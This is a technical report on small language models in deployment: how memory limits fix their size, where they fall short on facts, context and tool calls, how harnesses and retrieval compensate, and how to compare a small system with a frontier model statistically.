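# Small language models in deployment: what they lack, and how far outside structure can make up for size

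## What a small model is and what can be put around it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it computes which piece of text should come next, adds it to the end and repeats. The calculation uses parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change when people use the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run in data centres. In this report, a small language model has fewer than about 3 billion, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a cheap server.

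Phone makers already ship small models widely. Gemini Nano, Google's built-in model for Android, is available on over 140 million devices (Android Developers Blog, 2026), and Apple builds a 3-billion-parameter model into its operating systems. A developer who runs the model on the user's device pays no fee per request, and the user's files can stay on the machine. But small models are weaker than frontier models, the most capable general models available at the time of a comparison. Frontier models hold far more facts, handle longer inputs and finish longer jobs. Developers therefore add search tools, checking programs and sometimes a larger model in reserve, and they often claim that these additions make up for the small model's size.

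### How a model produces text

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones; 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words. To answer a question, a model runs its network to produce one token, appends that token to the input and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 runs. The model does not go back to correct earlier tokens, so a wrong figure in the first line of an answer becomes part of the input for every line after it.

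The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own unfinished answer all have to fit inside it. Text outside the window has no effect on the output, and nothing carries over from one request to the next unless a program puts it back into the input.

Before they answer, many recent models write out their reasoning and intermediate results, called a chain of thought. Each result then becomes part of the input, where later steps can use it. Writing the chain of thought takes time and uses space in the context window. According to Liquid AI's page *LFM2.5-2.6B*, its 2.6-billion-parameter model writes one before every answer. Developers can turn this on or off in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models.

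Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB. Quantization rounds each weight to a coarser scale. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, and the same model shrinks to about 1.5 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors that convert the rounded values back to approximate weights. The rounding can make the model worse. Google reduces this loss in quality in some versions of Gemma by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adjust to it.

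### Why the line falls near 3 billion

The line near 3 billion comes from the memory in ordinary phones. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected an average of 8.5 GB per smartphone in 2026, with 12 GB typical for high-end phones, 8 GB for mid-range and about 4 GB for entry-level. An app gets only part of that. PrismML, which sells heavily compressed models, puts the memory available to a model at about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026). That memory has to hold both the model's weights and the working data it keeps for every token in its window.

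*Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) benchmarked models at 4 bits or fewer on an iPhone 17 Pro. A model with 2.6 billion parameters took 2.3 GB of memory, one with 3 billion took 4.0 GB, and two with 9 billion took 6.9 GB each. The two largest ran, so PrismML's 6 GB is only a rough ceiling, but they left little room for the operating system and other apps. If a model can also use half the memory on an 8 GB phone, it gets about 4 GB, which is just enough for 3 billion parameters but too little for 9 billion.

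Benchmark makers draw the boundary more loosely. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that publishes speed tests for AI hardware, chose models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for its new Android tests. Compression can also let a model with many more parameters fit in the same memory. PrismML stores a model of 27 billion parameters at about one bit per weight, in 3.9 GB, and runs it on an iPhone. In the company's own tests, the model keeps 90% of its original average score. It could count as small under a limit in gigabytes, but not under a limit in parameters. Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by memory footprint, but for now most benchmark makers sort their results by parameter count, and 3 billion is a convenient cutoff.

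### What a size label counts

Models with "2B" in their names can need very different amounts of memory. For MiniCPM5-2B, which the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB released in September 2026, the "2B" is close to a literal count of parameters. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B* gives the total as 2,516,756,480. About half a billion of those parameters are in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the remaining 2 billion or so match the name.

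Gemma 4 E2B takes the same practice much further. The E stands for "effective", and Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings. Every layer has its own small embedding for each token, and the model looks up only the entries it needs, so the embedding tables add little computation. They still take up space. Google estimates 2.9 GB for the standard 4-bit version, though mobile builds that store some layers at 2 bits take 1.1 GB. Among rival makers, Liquid AI lists the model at 5.1 billion parameters in a comparison table, while OpenBMB places it in the 2B class, beside its own model.

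LFM2.5-24B-A2B is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers hold a set of alternative blocks and a selector picks a few of them for each token. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes 64 such blocks per layer, of which four run at a time, so 2 billion of the 24 billion parameters are active per token. This makes the model fast but not small, because the next token may need different blocks and the device normally has to hold them all. Google gives the same reason why its own mixture of experts, with 26 billion parameters and about 4 billion active, needs 14.4 GB at 4 bits.

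Apple gets around the rule on its best devices. Its AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active. The full set stays in flash storage, the slower memory that holds a phone's photos and apps. Because flash is too slow to swap blocks of parameters at every token, the model selects its blocks once per prompt, with occasional changes along the way, and loads only those into working memory.

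A score for a "2B active" model is evidence about what a fast model can do, but only weak evidence about what a model with 2 billion total parameters can do. In this report, "small" refers to the total number of parameters. Gemma 4 E2B is too large to count as small by that definition, though its computation per token is within the small range, so its results should be reported with both figures.

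### Two current small models

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 27, 2026) presents LFM3-1.7B, a text model that takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits and has an advertised context window of 256,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words. The company trained it to work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps by operating other software. Liquid AI suggests using it for jobs such as sorting an inbox, managing a calendar and researching topics on the web. The company reports that the model competes with others several times its size on such tasks, but that larger models still do better on programming and knowledge.

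MiniCPM5-2B has an advertised context window of 131,072 tokens, or about 98,000 words. OpenBMB offers 4-bit versions but publishes no memory figure for them. The parameters alone would take up about 1.3 GB at half a byte each. A fair guess for total memory use is the 2.3 GB that Artificial Analysis measured for LFM2.5-2.6B, a model of nearly the same size. OpenBMB aims the model at local assistants, coding and tool use. In OpenBMB's own tests, it scores higher on average than several models with about twice as many parameters, but lower than the best of them on general knowledge.

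Both makers also encourage customers to fine-tune these models, which changes the weights by continuing the training on the customer's own data. A company that uses the model unchanged has to work with its capacity, meaning what the model can do by itself: the facts it stores, the text it can use at once and the computation it spends on each token.

### Where small models fall short

Small models most obviously lack facts. Without outside text, a model has to draw facts from its weights, and a small model has few weights. Liquid AI recommends against using LFM2.5-2.6B for knowledge-heavy tasks, and Google DeepMind warns that its models, including the large ones, "are not knowledge bases" and may state things that are wrong or out of date. Models of every size lack some facts, such as a company's travel policy that wasn't in their training data.

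Usable context is the input length up to which a model still answers reliably, and it can be far shorter than the advertised window. LFM2.5-2.6B has a window of 131,072 tokens, but it scored 0.7 out of 100 in OpenBMB's tests on NoLiMa, a benchmark of finding facts in long texts. MiniCPM5-2B scored 68.1. Phones shorten the window further because every token in it takes memory. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, the realistic limit on phones is often under 4,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of the window Liquid AI advertises for LFM3-1.7B.

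Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps a model can carry out correctly in a row. Because each step builds on the one before, one mistake can ruin a long calculation even if every other step is sound. Artificial Analysis left two well-known tests of long, multi-step work out of its phone benchmark because small models rarely finish the tasks.

Finally, small models fall short on tool calls, which are structured requests a model writes to make another program act, for example by running a search or looking something up in a database. The model has to pick the right tool, fill in the right values and recognise when no tool fits. Artificial Analysis tests all of this separately and counts a call that the software cannot execute as a failure. Some failures may come from outside the model, because the company also found phone software that drops one of several simultaneous calls or fails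 to pass them on properly.

### What developers add, and one request from start to finish

External structure is everything developers add outside the model's weights, and it comes in three kinds. A harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the loop that calls the model again after each step, and the checks and limits on what it may do. External memory is text or data that a program stores outside the model and adds to the input when the model needs it. Routing is choosing which model handles a request or a step. In a cascade, a common form of routing, the small model answers first and doubtful answers go on to a larger one. PrismML proposes that its phone model handle private and easier work on the device and that the hardest steps go to the cloud.

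Suppose an employee asks an assistant on a laptop to approve form 217, the budget for a conference trip. The form lists 610 euros for flights, 1,240 for a hotel and 450 for fees, and the person who filled it in wrote 1,900 as the total. Company policy requires a director's signature for budgets above 2,000 euros, and this form has none.

The harness first combines the employee's request with a few instructions and a description of the available tools, such as one that fetches a form by its number, one that searches the policy manual and one that records an approval. The small model cannot open the form itself, so it writes a tool call with the name of the form-fetching tool and the number 217. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the number is valid, runs the lookup and adds the result to the input, and then the model runs again. Liquid AI describes the same cycle for LFM2.5-2.6B,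 using a recruiter's question about a job candidate as the example. The developer defines the tools, the model writes a call, a program executes it, and the model turns the result into a plain answer.

The model next needs the policy, which is not in its weights. The manual may run to hundreds of pages, more than the model can use at once even if it fits in the context window. The model therefore writes a search call, and the external memory returns the one paragraph on travel spending. With the form and that paragraph in its context, the model compares 1,900 with 2,000 and writes a call to approve the trip.

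Before the harness executes any approval, a few lines of ordinary code add up the items on the form and get 2,300, which doesn't match the total. The developer has written a rule that sends every mismatch to a larger model, together with the form and the policy paragraph. The larger model answers that the trip needs a director's signature. The harness blocks the approval, and the small model drafts a short request for the employee to correct the total and get the form signed.

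The example makes the harness look better than it is, because a developer could foresee the error. Code can add three numbers reliably, and a rule about totals is easy to write. If the hotel bill had covered two nights after the conference ended, the sum would have been correct and no rule would have caught the problem. The small model would have had to notice the dates itself, or at least give an answer uncertain enough for the case to be escalated.

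A program can easily fetch a paragraph of policy for a model whose weights are fixed. It is less clear that a program can supply the judgement to notice something odd on a form, and even for facts the help has limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, LFM3-1.7B rose from 7.2% to 13.9% when Liquid AI let it use tools. Qwen3.5-9B, with more than five times the parameters, reached 16.4% without tools.

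## Measuring the gap on your own task

Few jobs resemble Humanity's Last Exam, so a score of 13.9% on it is weak evidence of whether a model can process travel forms. Public benchmarks can help a developer choose which models to try, but to find out whether a small model can do a particular job, the developer has to test it on cases from that job and give the same cases to a frontier model.

### Cases, a pass rule and two models

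For the travel-form assistant, the developer might collect 200 real forms in their usual proportions, including awkward ones with foreign currencies or hotel nights after the conference ended. Someone who knows the policy writes down the right outcome for each form before seeing any model's answer. Forms the developer used while writing the prompts and rules should stay out of the test, because the system is already tuned to them.

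The pass rule has to be precise enough that two people would grade the same answer the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a useful approach in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows across several business apps. The test separates objectives, which the model must achieve, from guardrails, which it must not break, and a task with a broken guardrail scores zero. For travel forms, the objective would be to make the right decision, and the guardrail would be never to approve a trip without a required signature.

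*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before any runs and not combining the measures into a composite score. Developers who set the threshold afterwards can always find one that the small model meets. A composite score could also let many correct decisions on easy forms make up for a few unauthorised approvals.

The developer then gives the same form and policy text to a current frontier model and to the bare small model, in the compressed version that users will have on their devices. The developer also records the frontier model's settings, since reasoning effort can change its score. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model of that name scores 57 on Artificial Analysis' general index at the highest reasoning effort and 43 at the lowest.

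The developer also can't assume that the frontier model gets everything right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. On its "divert" tasks, no agent, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, got more than 11% right on all three attempts. On a job like that, a small model could match the frontier model and still be too unreliable to use.

### How many cases

Suppose the small model passes 40 of 50 forms. Its pass rate is 80%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 67% to 89%. The same result could come from a model that fails one form in three or from one that fails one in nine. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many forms, so 160 passes in 200 narrows it to about 74% to 85%, and 640 in 800 to about 77% to 83%.

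Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can get the same form right on one run and wrong on the next. The developer should therefore run every case several times, but repeats don't replace new cases. Running 50 forms four times gives 200 results. If the model fails the same ten forms every time, the extra 150 results add no information about forms outside the sample. The safe method is to average the runs for each form and then calculate the interval over the 50 forms.

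### Comparing the models form by form

Because both models see the same forms, the developer can compare them one form at a time. In this invented result, the frontier model passes 180 of 200 forms and the small model passes 160:

| | Small model passes | Small model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model passes | 150 | 30 |
| Frontier model fails | 10 | 10 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 40 forms on which the models differ, because the 160 on which they agree don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, the 40 would split like coin tosses, and a split of 30 to 10 or more uneven would come up about once in 450 tries. The frontier model is ahead by 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16.

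*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) extends this to repeated runs. It counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, and applies McNemar's test to those labels. A model that improves from one success to four in five runs of a task would show no change under that rule, so the paper also compares the number of successes per task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Suppose the developer then adds a policy search and some checks, and the small system passes 176 forms against the frontier model's 180. Fourteen forms pass only with the frontier model and ten only with the small system. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but that does not show the two are equally good. A test on 20 forms would also rarely find a significant difference, even if one model were much better.

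An equivalence test treats the systems as different unless the data show that they match. Before the runs, the developer decides how large a difference would be tolerable, perhaps 5 points. On 10,000 forms a year, that means accepting up to 500 extra errors. The developer then calculates a 90% interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval falls inside the margin. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%. Here the frontier model's lead is 2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6. The interval extends past the 5-point margin, so the developer can't claim equivalence. If 800 forms gave the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0 to 4, and the developer could.

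### Long tasks

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. If errors are independent, a model's chance of finishing such a task is its per-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. At 95% per step, a model completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task about 82% of the time, so a difference of 4 points per step becomes 46 points on the whole task. To finish 90% of the time, the model would need about 99.5% per step.

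Real tasks rarely match these assumptions. A model may detect its own mistake when a tool returns an error, a program may detect it, or the harness may run each step several times and take a vote. Errors also cluster, because some steps are much harder than others. The arithmetic is still a reason to test complete tasks of realistic length, since success rates of 95% and 99% per step look almost the same when steps are tested one at a time.

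Errors compound in the same way when an answer must meet many criteria. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 each, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and MiniCPM5-2B passed 1% in results published a few days later (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If all the criteria were equally hard and independent, the models would have met about 92% and 70% of them, respectively. The small model therefore looks much worse when judged by tasks passed than by criteria met. The right measure for a job depends on whether an answer that meets 70% of the criteria is useful.

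### Repeated runs

A model that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it eight times in a row only about 17% of the time, if the runs are independent. Researchers write the chance of passing k times out of k as pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of passing at least once in k attempts, which matters only if a person or program can recognise a successful attempt.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents under production-like stress, points out that real runs often depart from the simple power formula. Two models can both average 80% on a set of forms but differ in how consistently they handle each one. If a model has an 80% chance on every form, it will get a given form right eight times in a row only 17% of the time. If it always passes four-fifths of the forms and always fails the rest, it will get 80% of them right all eight times. The second model is far easier to use, because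 the developer can look for what the difficult forms have in common and send them elsewhere.

Liquid AI reports that LFM3-1.7B averaged 68.6 on Claw-Eval, an agent benchmark, and passed 51.4% of tasks in all three runs. If the average were a pass rate that applied equally to every task, the model would pass only about 32% of tasks in all three runs, so it probably passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-4B (4.7 billion parameters) had almost the same average, 62.6 and 62.0, but Qwen3.5-4B passed 43.0% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 37.5% for LFM2.5-2.6B.

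A few runs per task give only a rough estimate. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and puts its chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%. The formula counts the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten trials, only one of which contains no failure. With nine successes the same formula gives 20%, and with ten it gives 100%. It is correct on average across many tasks, but it varies too much to support a claim about one task. Raising 80% to the eighth power gives 17% instead, but this assumes that the true success rate is exactly 80%.

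Runs that reach the same result can still differ in how much computing and money they use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of both each time. On a phone, a run that takes ten times as long as usual may count as a failure even if the answer is right.

### Recovery and gap closed

Recovery is the small system's score divided by the frontier model's score. Gap closed is the small system's gain over the bare small model, divided by the original distance between the bare model and the frontier model. With a frontier score of 90 and a system score of 80, the two measures come out like this:

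| Bare small model | Small system | Frontier model | Recovery | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 90 | 89% | 83% |
| 60 | 80 | 90 | 89% | 67% |

Recovery measures how close the system comes to the frontier, and gap closed measures how much of the distance the added structure covered. In the second row, the bare model already had a recovery of 67%. Recovery, or better still the plain difference in points, is useful for deciding whether to deploy the system, while gap closed is useful for deciding whether the harness is worth building.

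Tools raised LFM3-1.7B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 7.2% to 13.9%, which closed little of the gap to a frontier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 74.2% with tools, so recovery is about 19% (13.9/74.2) and gap closed is about 10% (6.7/67.0). These ratios are approximate because each company ran its own tests with its own tools.

Gap closed becomes unstable when the original distance is small. If the bare model scores 84, the system 87 and the frontier model 90, the gap closed is 50%, but on 200 cases each of those scores is uncertain by 4 or 5 points, so the ratio could be almost anything. One way to show this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the original cases, with repetition allowed, and recalculates the ratio. After thousands of repeats, the report can give the range that holds the middle 95% of results.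 Readers also need the three underlying scores and whether the frontier model had the same documents and tools. If it had none, the small system had an advantage, and gap closed could exceed 100%.

Recovery cannot be used on some scales. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a model gets right. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* lists MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and Qwen3.5 2B at 177. The research group Epoch AI explains that absolute values on its own index are meaningless and only comparisons between models count. The 44-point difference between the two models is therefore meaningful, but it does not show that MiniCPM5-2B is 25% better. Gap closed can still be used on such a scale because it depends only on differences.

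Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, have the same property. Artificial Analysis rates MiniCPM5-2B at 831 on a test of real work tasks with a human baseline of 1,000. Under the usual Elo formula, this means it would win about 27% of comparisons with the human work, not that it is 83% as good as a person.

### Where small and frontier models stood in late 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a convenient general measure because one company runs the tests on every model. Version 5.0 combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. LFM3-1.7B scores 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI*, while GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at the highest effort. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to the best models is probably larger now.

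Scores from different versions are not comparable. MiniCPM5-2B scored 23 on version 4.1.1 and 15 on version 4.2 with the same weights, because the company had changed the tests and how much each one counts. The Progress Index puts MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and LFM3-1.7B at 216, but comparing the 23 with LFM3-1.7B's 6 would make MiniCPM5-2B look several times better. Old scores also stay in circulation. When Raschka (2026) updated a gallery of model designs on November 2, only 15 of its 110 entries had a version 5.0 total.

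Results on single tests are more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall, which gives a frontier figure for facts without outside help. These are the closest available pairs:

| Test | Small model | Frontier model | Small ÷ frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience, accuracy) | MiniCPM5-2B, 8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67.2% | 12% |
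| Academic questions with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | LFM3-1.7B, 13.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 74.2% | 19% |
| Long professional documents (GDP.pdf) | MiniCPM5-2B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 33.2% | 3% |

Small models do much better on some narrower jobs. In OpenBMB's own tests, MiniCPM5-2B scored 97.1% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support calls, so no model could beat it by more than 3 points. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* reports that the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B scored 81% on the same benchmark but zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of programming and system administration tasks.

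### What the averages hide

A small model can earn points on an index by declining to answer. In version 5.0, 5 of the 100 points depend on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one, so a model that declined every question would get all five. LFM3-1.7B's total is 6. Liquid AI reports that on the public questions the model avoided a wrong answer in 93% of the cases it did not get right, which would be worth 4.6 points. The public results cannot carry over exactly, because the model's reported 41% on the public version of AutomationBench would add another 2 points and push the total above 6. Still, much of the score probably comes from declining to answer. This habit is useful in an assistant with a search tool, but it is not evidence that the model can do the work in the other eight tests.

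The index also has a floor, because Artificial Analysis converts any Elo rating of 500 or less to zero on AA-Briefcase, the index's most heavily weighted knowledge-work test. MiniCPM5-2B was rated 438 on the previous version of that test. On a similar test, MiniCPM5-2B was rated 831 and LFM2.5-2.6B was rated 204. Two small models can differ widely in usefulness and both get zero if their ratings fall below the floor.

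Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* notes that a model's average accuracy "says little about why it succeeds, where it fails", or how its abilities carry over to other tasks. In customer service, for example, MiniCPM5-2B scores 97% on the telecom test and 21% on τ³-Banking, a test from the same family. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, the banking test requires the agent to search a large, unstructured knowledge base and make several tool calls to resolve each request. The two scores average 59%, which is far from the model's score on either test. A company that wants to automate its support desk would first have to find out which test its own calls resemble.

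## Supplying facts the model does not hold

When a small model fails on a travel form, it may lack a fact, reason badly or lose track of the input. Missing facts are the first problem to address, because factual knowledge depends on model size more than other abilities do and a program can often supply facts from outside the model.

### Why facts depend on size

A model that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen. But the year a museum opened can't be worked out from anything else the model has learned, so the weights have to store it separately. Storing one of about 500 possible years takes about 9 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can't reduce that number by much.

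Li asked 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. At a given size, newer models gained 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that rely on reasoning, the gain at a given size was about 2 points a month. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual accuracy better than active parameters did.

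The same split shows up within one model family. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the general index score of Alibaba's 4B model rose from 18 to 27 in one generation, while its accuracy on the recall test AA-Omniscience barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%.

### How much 2 billion parameters can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge models store. They invented biographies with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, trained models only on these, and calculated how many bits a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

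Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them if it has memorised them. Their models, with up to about 7 million parameters, stored about 3.6 bits each. When *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method with a different set of models, it came to only about 0.8, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. Multiplied up to 2 billion parameters, the estimates look like this:

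| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 900 MB |
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 500 MB |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 250 MB |
| Random strings, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 200 MB |
| Invented facts after 4-bit compression, Allen-Zhu and Li | 0.7 | 175 MB |

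Even 500 MB can hold many facts, enough for some 80 million of the invented biographies at about 50 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, 20.5 billion words in all, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that rate, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words contain about 3 billion bits, or 375 MB. A 2-billion-parameter model could just hold that much at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but less than half of it with weights stored in 4 bits, as on most phones.

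Real models recall far less than this, partly because they also need weights for language and procedures, and partly because of the text they are trained on. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold if it saw each fact 100 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to twofold. Only the model's maker can change the training text, so a developer who takes the weights as they are has to find out what the model recalls and supply the rest.

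### What small models recall, and what they invent

Li's results include several models under 3 billion parameters. The middle tier below contains questions that a 32-billion-parameter model could answer but a 7-billion-parameter model could not. Questions in the fifth tier required a model with about a trillion parameters.

| Model | Correct, average of all tiers | Wrong answers, middle tier | Wrong answers, fifth tier |
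|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.4% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.6% | 42% | 6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 30.1% | 83% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1% | 4% |

The small models earned most of their points on the two easiest tiers. On the fifth tier, both 1B models got almost nothing right, but Gemma gave a wrong answer nearly every time, while Llama usually declined to answer. A harness can run a search when the output is "I don't know", but it has no such cue when the output is a plausible but wrong year.

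How often a model invents an answer depends more on its training than on its size. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The authors tell every model that declining is better than guessing. Qwen3.5 9B still had a hallucination rate of 82%, with 14.7% accuracy, while Liquid AI reports that the much smaller LFM3-1.7B usually declines when it does not know the answer. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

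Error rates also vary with the type of fact. Across the models Li tested, wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on founding years but stayed under 1% on capital cities. Many four-digit numbers are plausible years, and most texts that mention a bridge or a town leave out when it was built or founded. A cautious developer would look up dates, amounts and version numbers every time, however confident the model's answer sounds.

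### Retrieval, step by step

The usual way to supply facts from external memory is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) built a typical system from Wikipedia articles.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages. Pandey cut the articles every 100 words. Short passages save space in the context window, but a cut can separate a rule from its exception.

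The program then builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. A dense index uses a separate model to convert each passage into a list of numbers (1,024 in Pandey's system), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

When a question arrives, the program searches the index. BM25, the standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. A dense search converts the question into numbers too and takes the nearest passages. Keyword search is good at finding "form 217", while a dense search is more likely to connect "overnight stay" with a paragraph about hotels. A hybrid search merges the two rankings, for instance by giving each passage 1/(60 + its rank) from each list and sorting by the sum.

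Finally, the harness puts the top few passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction, and the model writes an answer.

Pandey's search found a passage containing the answer in its top five results for 10.5% of questions with BM25, 16.3% with dense search and 14.9% with the hybrid. The rates are low partly because the collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia. Using the top 20 passages raised the dense search rate to 22.9%, but 20 passages of 100 words come to about 2,700 tokens. On a phone with a realistic limit under 4,000 tokens, that leaves little room for anything else, and longer inputs cause other problems.

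### With the answer already in the prompt

To separate bad searching from bad reading, Pandey also skipped the search and put a passage that contained the answer at the top of the prompt. This was possible for 756 of the 1,000 questions. Each model first answered without any text, which sorted the questions into those it could answer alone and those it could not. All four models ran at 4 bits:

| Correct answers | 0.36B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
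|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not answer alone, given search results | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Could not answer alone, given the answer-bearing passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Could answer alone, given search results | – | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Could answer alone, given the answer-bearing passage | – | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

(The 0.36B model could answer only 11 questions alone, too few for a useful percentage.)

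When given a passage that contained the answer, the models failed mostly by giving answers unrelated to it. These made up 64% of the 1.5B model's failures and 73% of the 3B's. The 1.5B model declined to answer in another 20% of its failures. The lower half of the table shows that added text also distracted the 1.5B model. It lost 57% of the answers it had got right alone when given the answer-bearing passage, and 64% when given ordinary search results. In a smaller test with search results, Pandey also told the 3B model that it could ignore the text if it didn't help. It got 12.5% right, compared with 12.0% under the stricter instruction and 19.5% with no text.

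These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey chose passages because they contained the words of the answer, and a passage can contain "1912" or "Paris" without being about the question. A 2% sample of Wikipedia is unlikely to hold the right article for three-quarters of the questions, so many of the matches must be accidental, and ignoring such a passage was not a mistake. Leaving out the 15% of passages that scored lowest changed the results by a point at most, but that is reassuring only if the score could detect accidental matches. Pandey also graded the answers strictly, and accepting wordy and partly correct ones would lift the 7B model from 14.6% to about 21%.

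The models are not recent either, and NoLiMa scores showed that newer small models differ widely in how well they find facts in a text. The study is good evidence that added text can do harm, but its results are a poor basis for predicting how well a current small model reads a passage that is actually about the question.

Whether retrieval helps depends on how much the model can already answer. Without retrieval, the 3B model answered 13.6% of the questions correctly. Ordinary search results lowered its accuracy on those questions by 53.6 points and raised it on the other 86.4% by 6.2 points, a net loss of about 2 points. With the passage that contains the answer, the same calculation gives a net gain of about 5 points. Retrieval can do little of this harm on questions about a company's travel policy, because the model can answer almost none of them without it.

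Some questions can be answered only by combining two passages. Suppose one paragraph of the manual requires a director's signature above 2,000 euros, and another says that conference fees don't count towards the limit. Form 217 totals 2,300 euros with its fees and 1,850 without them. A model that uses only the first paragraph will wrongly ask for a signature. Half of Pandey's questions came from HotpotQA, which requires linking two facts, but the test guaranteed only that one passage contained the answer, so its results are weak evidence of how well models combine passages. The developer can avoid some of these cases by writing the rule and its exception into one passage before building the index.

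At other times the documents contain no answer, and the model should say so. The 2026 benchmark *Refusing the Impossible* tested something similar without documents, by asking for code that could not exist or that relied on invented components. Four models of 7 billion parameters or fewer made up an answer 77% of the time, and did so every time in the group of requests about packages from npm and crates, the public code libraries for JavaScript and Rust. Models of 80 billion or more made up answers to 32% of the theoretically impossible requests, against 84% for the small models, but still did so for 61% of requests about plausible things that don't exist. Using a larger model therefore only partly solves the problem, and a program can check whether a package exists far more reliably than either group. In a retrieval system, the harness can likewise reply "not found" itself when no passage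 matches the question well.

### Knowing what to look up

A search helps only if the model looks for the right thing. If a travel form lists an ESTA fee and the manual has a rule on "visas and entry permits", a model that doesn't recognise ESTA as the United States' online travel authorisation has no reason to search for that rule. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about acronyms, arguing that a model needs some stored knowledge to search efficiently.

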